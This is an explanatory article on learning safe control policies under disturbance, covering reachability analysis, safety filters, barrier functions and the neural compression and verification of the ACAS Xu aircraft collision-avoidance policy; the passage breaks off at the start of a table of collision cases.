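# Learning safe and robust control policies under high environmental uncertainty

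## What it means for a controller to be safe under disturbance

A control policy is a rule that gives a machine's control action for each state or observation. Autopilots, driver-assistance systems and walking robots all use control policies. Safe control is the branch of control engineering that seeks policies that keep a machine out of states it must never enter. This is hardest when wind, currents, pushes, sensor noise or errors in the engineer's model are large compared with what the motors can do. The main mathematical tool is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It solves a decision problem by working backwards from the end. The exact calculation is infeasible for complex machines, so engineers now train neural networks to approximate its results.

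A small camera drone filming beside the wall of a house is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its state is the list of numbers that describe it at a moment, here its distance from the wall and its speed towards the wall. The control is the push of the rotors. The disturbance is any influence on the motion that the policy does not choose. Wind is the obvious one, but Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, put motor wear and modelling error under the same symbol. The failure set contains the states that the drone must never enter, those at distance zero or less. One run of a policy from a starting state, in the air or in simulation, is a rollout. If x is the state, u the control and d the disturbance, the motion from step k to step k+1 follows

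x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), d(k) ).

A drone outside the failure set may already be unable to avoid failure. Suppose it is flying towards a wall at 4 m/s and its rotors can slow it by at most 4 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop, so at 1.5 metres from the wall it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. A steady wind that accelerates it towards the wall at 1 m/s² leaves only 3 m/s² for braking and increases the stopping distance to about 2.7 metres. If the wind accelerates it by more than 4 m/s², the drone eventually hits the wall from any starting distance. The safe set is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure under every allowed disturbance. This set shrinks as the allowed disturbance grows, and can become empty.

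### The safety value

Let l(x) be the safety margin of a state, a number that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the drone, the distance to the wall will do. The safety value V(x,k) is the smallest margin on the way ahead, from step k to the final step K, under best control and worst disturbance. At the last step it equals l(x). Before that it obeys a recursion, given in this form by Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*:

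V(x,k) = min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V( f(x,u,d), k+1 ) ).

The current safety value is the smaller of the current margin and the safety value one step later, assuming the best control and the worst disturbance for that control. A positive value means the controller can avoid failure until step K under every allowed disturbance. A value of zero or less means that, whatever the controller does, some allowed disturbance can cause failure.

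The formula takes a minimum over time, whereas most optimisation problems, including ordinary reinforcement learning, add up rewards. A long stretch of comfortable flight therefore cannot make up for one collision with a wall. The minimum over d also sits inside the maximum over u, so the disturbance is chosen after the control, even though real wind does not react to rotors. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, justify this order by noting that one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for the chosen control, and a guarantee has to cover it.

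Reachability analysis is the general name for computing the states from which a machine can avoid failure or reach a target. When time runs continuously, the recursion turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, write it as

0 = min( l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x,u,d) ),

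where ∇V lists the slopes of V along each coordinate of the state. Either the present margin is the worst one still to come, and V equals l, or the worst lies ahead, and V stays constant along the motion that best control and worst disturbance produce.

The probabilistic counterpart needs a distribution for the disturbance instead of a bound. An expectation takes the place of the minimum over d, and the margin gives way to a plain yes or no. Let P(x,k) be the greatest achievable probability of staying out of the failure set from step k to step K. It is 0 for states in the failure set. For all others it is 1 at the last step and, before that,

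P(x,k) = max over u of the expectation over d of P( f(x,u,d), k+1 ).

*Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) sets out this recursion and the corresponding one for the lowest probability of safety that any policy could produce. Switching from margin to a yes-or-no measure is essential because an average margin of two metres is compatible with frequent crashes, whereas P depends directly on how often crashes occur.

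Many tasks also have a destination. In a reach-avoid problem the machine must reach a target set without first entering the failure set. Let r(x) be positive inside the target. With positive still meaning good, the worst-case recursion becomes

V(x,k) = min( l(x), max( r(x), max over u of min over d of V( f(x,u,d), k+1 ) ) ),

and V(x,K) is the smaller of l and r. The new inner maximum lets the machine succeed now, by standing in the target, or later. The outer minimum still vetoes any path through failure. Published versions often reverse the signs, as Feng and colleagues do for this problem, so a "negative value" can mean success in one paper and disaster in the next. In the probabilistic version the value is 1 in the target, 0 in the failure set and the best expected next value everywhere else.

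### A drone, a wall and a gust

A small example shows how much the two notions can differ. The drone is at position 1, 2, 3 or 4, measured in metres from the wall. Position 0 or below is failure, and a drone that gets there stays there. At each step the control adds 1 to the position, the most the rotors can do, and with probability 0.1 a gust subtracts 2. A tether caps the position at 4. A calm step therefore moves the drone 1 metre away from the wall, or leaves it at 4, and a gusty step moves it 1 metre closer.

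In the worst case, a gust hits at every step and the drone loses one metre each time. The margin is the drone's position, measured in metres from the wall. Over three steps, a drone starting at 4 passes through 3 and 2 and ends at 1, so its safety value is 1 and it is safe. A drone starting at 3 reaches the wall at the third step, and drones starting at 2 and 1 reach it sooner, so only position 4 is worst-case safe. With a fourth step, the drone starting at 4 also hits the wall, and no position is worst-case safe.

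Now the probabilities. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, give the recursion for a system whose control is already settled: the failure probability is 1 in the failure set, and elsewhere it is the expected failure probability one step later. With one step to go, only a drone at 1 can fail, with probability 0.1. With two steps to go, a drone at 2 fails if two gusts come in a row, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while the figure for position 1 is still 0.1, since a calm first step takes that drone to 2, out of reach of a single gust. With three steps to go:

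- from 3, the drone needs three gusts in a row: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001;
- from 2, a first gust leaves it at 1 with two steps to go, and a calm first step takes it to 3, from which two gusts cannot reach the wall: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01;
- from 1, it fails at once with probability 0.1, or moves to 2 and fails from there: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

| Start | Safety value, 3 steps | Failure probability, 3 steps | Safety value, 4 steps | Failure probability, 4 steps |
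|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0118 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.109 | 0 | 0.109 |

Over four steps, the worst-case calculation classifies every position as unsafe, although a drone at 1 is about a thousand times more likely to crash than a drone at 4. The calculation is correct, but it is based only on the most damaging sequence of gusts, which has a probability of one in ten thousand.

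The worst-case and probabilistic notions of safety disagree here because the gust (2) is stronger than the control (1). If the gust is weakened to 1, the rotors cancel it exactly, so every position from 1 to 4 is worst-case safe forever and has zero probability of failure. The two notions can therefore agree when disturbances are weak, but strong disturbances can shrink the worst-case safe set to nothing even when most flights still end safely. Choi and colleagues note that if this set is empty, no controller can guarantee safety against the worst disturbance.

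Over unlimited time, however, the drone is certain to fail. Four gusts in a row bring it down from any position, and every block of four steps has a 0.0001 probability of being all gusts. The chance of surviving n blocks is therefore at most 0.9999 to the power n, which approaches zero as n grows. Starting from 4, the drone lasts 9,220 steps on average. Its chance of failing is about 1% within 100 steps and about two thirds within 10,000. Claims of probabilistic safety for such systems therefore need a time limit. Chen and colleagues say that research moved from infinite to finite horizons because safety forever is hard to achieve for most practical systems.

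The reach-avoid version gives more favorable results for the same drone. Suppose the target is position 4 and the drone has three steps to reach it. The probability that it does so without touching the wall first is 0.981 from position 3, 0.81 from position 2 and 0.729 from position 1. In the worst case, it does not reach the target from any of these positions.

### Worst-case or probabilistic safety

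Hsu and colleagues formally relate worst-case and probabilistic safety. A controller is safe in the worst case if it keeps the state out of the failure set for every sequence of disturbances within a stated bound. It is probabilistically safe if it does so with probability at least 1 − δ under a stated distribution of disturbances. The two definitions are equivalent if δ is zero and the distribution covers the whole bounded set. If δ is larger, a probabilistically safe controller can fail catastrophically even when every modelling assumption holds.

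Whether a probabilistic safety guarantee suits a machine depends partly on how serious a failure would be. Hsu and colleagues accept rare failures in a robot vacuum cleaner so that it can work in untidy, unpredictable homes. They are warier of probabilities in autonomous driving. Many dangerous events on the road are extreme and hence rare, so a statistical assessment can pass a car that always fails in a particular situation if that situation is rare enough.

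Worst-case safety requires a bound on the disturbance, which can be difficult to find. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states that known, fixed bounds are uncommon in practice and lead to overly cautious behaviour. Under some standard noise models, no bound exists. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) concludes this for systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which can take any size.

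An engineer can still use a level that the noise rarely exceeds as the bound, but the resulting analysis is very conservative. To cover a thousand steps of Gaussian noise with 99% probability, the bound must be about 4.4 standard deviations. The worst-case calculation then assumes a push of that size in the same harmful direction at every step, which totals about 4,400 standard deviations if the pushes simply add up. Independent random pushes mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 32 standard deviations. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) analyzes this method for a general class of systems and finds its result far more conservative than a bound built from the probabilities directly.

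Neither guarantee is absolute, and Hsu and colleagues reject the complaint that formal methods promise "absolute safety". Each guarantee holds only within an operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. They can state these conditions as a bound on the wind or as a distribution of winds. If the real wind exceeds the bound or follows a different distribution, the guarantee no longer holds. The worst-case guarantee has a practical advantage because a single anemometer reading can reveal that the wind has exceeded the bound, whereas an error in the probability of rare gusts may take years to detect.

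### Why large problems need learning

The gust example has four positions, so its recursion fits in a small table. The classical method for real machines is the same in principle. It stores V at each point of a grid over the state space and works backwards in time. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With 100 points along each coordinate, two coordinates need 10,000 entries and six need 10¹², or about four terabytes at four bytes each. A full model of a four-rotor drone has 13 coordinates (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates) and needs 10²⁶ entries. The solver must also search over controls and disturbances at every entry and time step.

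*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods at six dimensions. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that can get past this limit by splitting a system into weakly coupled parts and solving each one separately, which made it possible to analyze a ten-dimensional drone model. However, many machines lack the structure these methods need.

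Some problems are small enough for a grid of this sort, such as the computed table that an aircraft collision-avoidance system consults in flight. For the rest, a neural network can replace the table. Its size does not have to grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, and it can be evaluated between the points on which it was trained. Training requires a target for each sampled state, meaning the number or action the network should output there, and the right-hand side of the recursion can be used to compute one. Feng and colleagues trained networks this way on problems with up to 80 dimensions. Learned solvers differ mainly in how they obtain the targets and keep errors from building up.

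Using a trained network instead of a grid solution reduces certainty. The grid solution's numerical error shrinks as the grid becomes finer. A trained network can be accurate nearly everywhere but wrong in one small region of the state space, and the positive number it outputs there can't be distinguished from a correct one by inspection.

### Bang-bang control

Once V is known, the safest action is the control that raises V fastest, or lets it fall most slowly, against the worst disturbance. This action has a simple form for the large class of machines whose control enters the motion linearly, so that dx/dt = f₀(x) + g(x)u + h(x)d. The control then affects the rate of change of V only through the term (∇V · g(x))u. This term is linear in u, so it is largest at one of the control's limits. The best control is the upper limit if ∇V · g(x) is positive and the lower limit if it is negative.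 The worst disturbance follows the opposite rule, using the sign of ∇V · h(x).

Bang-bang control is control that always stays at one of its limits. Bansal and colleagues derive it for a simple car that moves at constant speed and controls only its turn rate. The turn rate appears in one term, multiplied by the slope of the value with respect to heading, so the best choice is full left or full right, depending on the sign of that slope. The drone at the wall is another example, since its rotors always push outwards at full power.

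This simplifies learning considerably, because the policy's training target only has to record which of two limits is right for each control. Feng and colleagues find the right limit by simulating both and comparing the values of the resulting states, which doesn't require computing gradients.

The rule is exact in continuous time, but a digital controller holds each action for a finite step, and the best action may then lie between the limits. For example, a drone in the middle of a narrow gate should hover, but if it can only use full thrust up or full thrust down, it oscillates around the centre line, which is called chattering. Feng and colleagues prove that for systems without a disturbance, the error from using only the limits vanishes as the step shrinks, because rapid switching approximates any intermediate action. They also offer a variant that tries the midpoint as well as the limits.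 In their tests on two simulated cars at a bottleneck, policies trained with steps of 0.05 to 0.15 seconds succeeded in 93% to nearly 100% of rollouts, compared with 79% at 0.3 seconds and 82% at 0.025 seconds. The shortest step did worse because learning errors can accumulate over more steps.

### Safety filters and barrier functions

A policy that only maximises safety is of little use, because the camera drone would stay as far from the wall as possible instead of filming it. A safety filter lets a separate policy handle the task, and replaces that policy's action only when it is unsafe. Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal filter exists in principle. It allows every action that keeps the next state inside the largest possible safe set under any disturbance, and overrides all others. The task policy can then come from any source, including reinforcement learning that doesn't account for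 walls.

Given a safety value V, the simplest filter leaves the task policy alone while V is comfortably positive and switches to the safest action when V gets close to zero. Choi and colleagues report two weaknesses of this switch. The control is jerky because the filter goes from not intervening to acting with full force. The safest action also depends on the gradient of V, so errors in the computed gradient do the most harm when the safety margin is smallest.

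A control barrier function gives a smoother filter. It is a function B of the state, positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge, for which some available control always satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −γB,

with γ a positive constant. B may shrink, but never faster than a decaying exponential, so it cannot reach zero from above. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built this kind of condition into a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time. As a filter, the problem reads: find the control closest to the task policy's action among those that satisfy the inequality.

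Suppose the drone now accepts speed commands and the wind can carry it towards the wall at up to 0.5 metres per second. Let B be the distance x, and let γ be 1 per second. For the worst wind, the inequality becomes u − 0.5 ≥ −x, where u is the commanded speed away from the wall. Four metres from the wall, the filter lets the drone approach at up to 3.5 metres per second. At one metre the limit is 0.5, so if the task policy commands an approach at 2, the filter reduces it to 0.5. At half a metre the drone may not approach at all, and if it is any closer, it must back away. A larger γ makes the drone brake later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) identifies this adjustability as the advantage over filters that intervene only at the boundary of the safe set.

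Finding a valid B is hard. Distance worked because the drone could change its speed instantly. If the drone has momentum, distance fails because the inequality may require more braking than the rotors can deliver. Engineers often design B by hand, but the region it protects is then usually smaller than the true safe set. Choi and colleagues combine the two approaches. They multiply each margin s seconds ahead by a growing exponential, e^(γs), before taking the minimum, and prove that the resulting value function recovers the largest safe set and supports the smoother filter. When γ is zero, the function reduces to the ordinary safety value. Computing it on a grid is still subject to the curse of dimensionality.

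Other filters use a backup policy, such as "brake and hover", instead of a value function. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) compares three of them, including model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the task policy followed by the backup manoeuvre, and accepts the task policy's action if the whole path stays safe. Gatekeeper searches for the latest moment at which switching to the backup would still work, so it intervenes no more often than model predictive shielding and sometimes less. All three can be too cautious because they assess an action by whether the backup could keep the machine safe afterwards, even where the task policy would have been safe without it.

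### What clean rollouts can show

A learned policy or filter comes without a proof, and the usual substitute is a large number of rollouts. The arithmetic for a spotless record is short. If the true failure rate per rollout is p, the chance that N independent rollouts all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Let b be the risk of error that the tester will tolerate. Any p for which this chance is below b is then implausible, and with confidence 1 − b the failure rate is at most

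1 − b^(1/N).

Fifty rollouts without a failure give an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure probability at 95% confidence (b = 0.05). Feng and colleagues ran a trial of this size and saw no collisions from a simulated racing car with a safety filter. Fifty runs are enough to show that the filter helped, since about half of the runs without it ended in a collision, but too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in thirty. The drone at position 3, which has a failure probability of 0.001 over three steps, would complete fifty rollouts without a failure about 95 times in 100. At position 2, where failure is ten times as likely, it would still do so about 60 times in 100.

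Lowering the limit to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 rollouts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra rollouts than lowering the limit. Feng and colleagues certify parts of the state space to a failure rate of at most 1% with b = 10⁻¹⁰, a one-in-ten-billion risk of being misled, which takes 2,292 rollouts without a failure. The share of the state space that passes such a test is the verified volume. Allowing one failure raises the number of rollouts needed for the 1% limit at the original confidence from 299 to 473.

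The formula assumes that the tester draws rollouts independently from the same mix of starting states and disturbances that the machine will meet in use. An engineer who repairs the policy after each crash and reruns the same tests breaks this assumption. The result also applies only to rollouts of the tested length, because risk accumulates over time. A 0.1% risk of failure per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. Sampling can support a claim about the probability of failure, but it cannot prove safety in the worst case. Random gusts will almost never produce the most harmful sequence, and a simulated adversary produces only the worst sequence that its designers or training found.

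Conformal prediction is a related technique that uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. Suppose a network predicts the smallest distance to the wall in each flight. The tester runs 99 fresh flights, records how much the network overestimated the distance in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 0.3 metres, then on the next flight the network will overestimate by no more than 0.3 metres with probability at least 95%. In general, for n calibration runs and a tolerated error probability α, the margin is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This guarantee holds for any error distribution and any network, however inaccurate, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the calibration runs. It no longer applies on a windier day than those in the calibration runs. The 95% is also an average over all flights, so errors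 may exceed the margin much more often from a particular starting state.

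## Aircraft collision avoidance and the neural copy of a computed policy

An encounter between two aircraft can be described with a few numbers, so engineers can compute a collision avoidance policy on a grid. The resulting table needs more memory than certified aircraft computers usually have, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. The networks' errors are unusually easy to count because the table holds a score for every advisory at every grid point.

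A collision-avoidance system is the last safeguard after flight planning and air traffic control, and it mostly acts in the final minute before a possible collision. Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies hand-written rules to the result. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reports that TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and that even small changes to its rules can have effects that are hard to predict. Its successor, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a policy computed from a probabilistic model. The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turns, because these aircraft often cannot climb or descend as fast.

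### From an encounter to a score table

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the part of ACAS Xu that advises turns. The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. The state has seven variables:

- the distance between the aircraft;
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading;
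- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory, which lets the policy avoid contradicting itself from one second to the next.

The policy chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The failure set consists of near mid-air collisions, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

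The intruder may turn, and the pilot may respond sluggishly. Designers treat these disturbances as random and model the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, published an open model of this kind called HorizontalCAS. In it, an ownship with a weak left advisory turns at 1.5 degrees per second with probability 0.5, and at 1 or 2 degrees per second with probability 0.25 each. The intruder flies straight with probability 0.5 and turns at 1 degree per second to either side with probability 0.25 each. Each advisory thus leads to nine possible next states.

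The model gives a large penalty for a near collision and smaller ones for alerts, for reversing the direction of an advisory and for other behaviour that pilots dislike. Dynamic programming then computes a score Q for every state s and advisory a:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × the expectation over s′ of [ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ],

where R is the immediate reward (here a penalty, so negative), s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later penalties. The best advisory is the one with the highest score.

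Unlike the safety value, this score adds up penalties and averages over the disturbance, so it balances safety against the nuisance of alerts. If the penalty were 1,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert, an alert would improve the expected score only if it lowered the probability of a near collision by more than 0.001. The computed policy is therefore optimal for the chosen penalties, but not necessarily safe in the worst case.

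The ACAS Xu grid has 120 million points with five scores at each, so the table contains 600 million numbers and takes up over 2 GB. Dynamic programming originally produced hundreds of gigabytes, which the designers cut by a factor of 180 to reach this size by removing points where the scores vary smoothly. Julian and colleagues estimated that a version under 120 MB would run on older avionics, which operators prefer to keep because certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive.

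### Training a network on the scores

The network is trained to reproduce all five scores at each grid point, rather than only the best advisory, because ACAS Xu uses the scores to deal with sensor noise. A filter turns the noisy measurements into a set of possible states with weights, and the system chooses the advisory with the highest weighted score. Suppose the filter gives 70% weight to a state where clear of conflict scores 0 and weak left scores −1, and 30% to a state where they score −10 and −1. The weighted scores are −3 and −1, so the system advises weak left. A weighted vote between the two states would have chosen clear of conflict, the best advisory in the likelier state, and missed the danger in the other. The scores also let the system combine the risks from several intruders.

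The usual way to train a network on numbers is to minimise the squared error. In many states, however, the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues replaced the squared error with an asymmetric loss, which penalises errors more heavily if they push the best advisory down or another advisory up. Julian and Kochenderfer give an explicit version. If e is the predicted score minus the true score and N is the number of advisories, the loss for one advisory is

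- c(N − 1)(e² + |e|) if it is the best advisory and the network scores it too low;
- c(e² + |e|) if it is not the best and the network scores it too high;
- e² otherwise.

They set c to 40. The factor N − 1 compensates for there being only one best advisory among N.

Suppose the true scores are −1.0 for weak left and −1.2 for clear of conflict, and two networks predict the other three scores exactly. The table gives each network's predictions and total loss, with N = 5.

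| | Weak left | Clear of conflict | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −1.0 | −1.2 | | |
| Network A | −1.15 | −1.05 | 0.045 | 34.5 |
| Network B | −0.8 | −1.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Network A's scores are closer to the true ones, so it has the lower squared error, but it recommends the wrong advisory. Network B keeps the scores in the right order and has a much lower asymmetric loss. In experiments by Julian and colleagues, a network trained with squared error kept 72 to 74% of the table's turn advisories, and one trained with the asymmetric loss kept 90 to 94%.

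The full network had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters. It took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size, and its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points. Decision trees of up to 100 MB differed at more than 6%. The network's average error is low partly because much of the grid is easy. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) points out that the clear-of-conflict advisory covers a large and fairly uniform part of the state space, and finds that networks do worst where the correct advisory is a turn, which is also where a wrong advisory matters most.

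### Speed and simulated encounters

Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise. The probability of a near collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. They attribute the improvement to the network's smooth interpolation between grid points. The table uses the nearest grid point, so its advisories change abruptly from one point to the next.

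But the network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They therefore split the grid by previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one network has to run for a given state, so the array of networks was slightly faster than the table. The first version of the array was less safe, and they traced the problem to two features of the scores.

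One extra penalty applied to the "clear of conflict" advisory while the aircraft were still on course to pass close to each other. It made the scores change abruptly, which a small continuous network fits badly, and the errors spread to other states. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training targets and used a formula to add it to the network's output.

The other feature was a set of adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so the adjustments often failed to change the network's choice. Julian and colleagues applied the adjustments before deciding which advisory the loss should treat as best.

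They compared each version with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters. An alert is "split" when the system interrupts it by announcing "clear of conflict" too soon.

| Policy | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
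| Penalty moved to a formula | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| In-flight adjustments also included | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The final networks were about as safe as the table. They had 21 fewer near collisions out of nearly 1,500, a smaller difference than chance alone would typically produce between two independent sets of runs this large. Agreement on a grid can be misleading, as the first version's policy looked much like the table's but led to 25% more near collisions.

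### Checks of single outputs

Later tests cover several systems with similar names. The early prototype is a set of 45 networks trained on an early ACAS Xu table. The standardised ACAS Xu uses tables. HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are notional models, open imitations built for research. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, asked the prototype's developers for its training data and code, but the developers could not release them for regulatory reasons and suggested HorizontalCAS instead.

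Simulation can test only finitely many points in a network's continuous range of inputs. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to check whole regions of inputs and applied it to the prototype. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear between the points where units switch on or off. Reluplex treats the network as a system of equations and searches for an input that breaks a stated rule, such as one requiring a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. If the search ends without finding such an input, the rule holds for every input in the region.

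Researchers wrote ten such rules for the prototype. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that 36 of the 45 networks are unsafe under these rules. The rules have since become a standard test for verification software, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses them. The competition includes 186 combinations of rule and network, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

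Jia and Rinard avoid the search by rounding each input to a grid before it enters the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a computer can try them all. For two networks trained on a modified HorizontalCAS table, there were 860,672 inputs, and trying them all took less than a second. Checking one rule took 0.002 seconds for either network, while the verification program ReluVal took 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger. But rounding to the table's own grid gives up the smooth interpolation that Julian and colleagues credited for the network's good results in simulation.

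A network can satisfy all ten rules and still cause a collision, because each rule covers only one advisory at one moment, and a collision results from a sequence of advisories and the motion between them.

### Following the aircraft through time

Closed-loop verification examines the network and the moving aircraft together. Julian and Kochenderfer divide the state space into small cells and use ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell. They then proceed as follows:

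1. Start with every cell that the aircraft could occupy when the system begins to act.
2. For each cell and each advisory possible in it, compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could reach one second later.
3. Mark every cell that overlaps this region as reachable.
4. Repeat until a near collision is reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

This method assumes that any advisory found in a cell could occur anywhere in it, and it rounds every region up to whole cells, so the computed set is larger than the true one. If the computed set contains no near collision, the system is safe under the assumed motion. A near collision in the computed set may come from a real flaw or only from the rounding.

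Sampling each cell instead would not give the same assurance. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, compared random sampling with ReluVal on a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Sampling missed one of the 344,127 combinations of cell and action that ReluVal found.

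VerticalCAS passed the closed-loop test for an intruder in level flight. The proof still held when the ownship's acceleration differed from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. The proof also failed with a three-second pilot delay. If a pilot who should descend is still following an older advisory to climb, the ownship can pass above the intruder, and the network then reverses its advisory, which can happen repeatedly. Allowing only one reversal restored the guarantee.

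HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, requiring 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours. The proof covers an ownship flying at 200 feet per second and an intruder flying straight at 185, and guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 feet. Slight turn-rate errors made a near collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks. The new system alerted more often but was provably safe for errors of up to 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety with position errors of 5%, or when the intruder was as fast as the ownship.

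These proofs assume much milder disturbances than the model that produced the policy. In the HorizontalCAS Markov model, for instance, the intruder may turn at 1 degree per second. Julian and Kochenderfer had to use a narrower range of turn rates in the proofs because a worst-case method does not account for how improbable a harmful sequence of turns is, so an intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the ownship could chase it.

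### Guarantees for random responses

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, keep the random responses and compute an upper limit on the probability of a near collision. Their method is a form of probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to violate a stated requirement. Like the closed-loop proofs, it divides the state space into cells and uses ReluVal to find the possible advisories. The limit P for a cell is 1 if the cell overlaps the failure set. Otherwise it is

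P(cell) = max over possible advisories of the sum over outcomes i of [ pᵢ × the largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach ],

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. If an outcome with probability 0.5 could lead to cells with limits of 0.02 and 0.10, the calculation uses 0.10 and adds 0.05 to the total. Chance thus determines how the aircraft respond, while every uncertainty caused by the cells counts as if the worst case were true. The result can be too high but never too low for the assumed model.

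In tests of the VerticalCAS networks, the ownship responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after a climb or descent advisory. The intruder keeps a steady vertical speed or accelerates up or down at an eighth of gravity, with equal probability. Starting 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near collision is below 0.0473 if both aircraft are in level flight, and below 0.0605 from any starting state. The highest limit is for a cell in which both aircraft are descending fast, with the intruder about 660 feet below.

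The 6% limit is far above the one or two near collisions per 10,000 encounters in the ACAS Xu simulations, but it applies to the worst starting cell under a pessimistic pilot model, while the simulation figure is an average over many encounters, most of them less dangerous. The 6% also includes error from the method's own rounding. In a smaller version of the problem, splitting critical cells more finely lowered the limit from 100%, which is uninformative, to 2.68%. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores, and Katz, Julian and colleagues expect more computation to lower the limit further.

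### Collisions in the early prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the prototype safe over its whole range of speeds. Earlier closed-loop proofs for these 45 networks had covered only specific scenarios. Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the networks:

- the intruder flies straight at constant speed;
- the ownship also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory immediately and exactly;
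- the sensors are perfect.

A collision meant entering a 500-foot-radius cylinder around the other aircraft after the two lost vertical separation. Bak and Tran checked for collisions once per second. The ownship could fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200. The system became active when the aircraft were 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart.

Bak and Tran's method, backreachability, starts from collisions and works backwards. As in Jia and Rinard's method, the system rounds the state before the network receives it. Bak and Tran divide all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set and each advisory, they calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then run the networks on the rounded states in that region and keep only the states in which the networks give that advisory. They repeat this step to trace every path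 that ends in a collision. If no path leads back beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system is safe. If one does, they replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the replay ends safely, they make the rounding finer and search again.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. The paper gives four in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final separation (ft) | Course of the encounter |
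|---|---|---|---|
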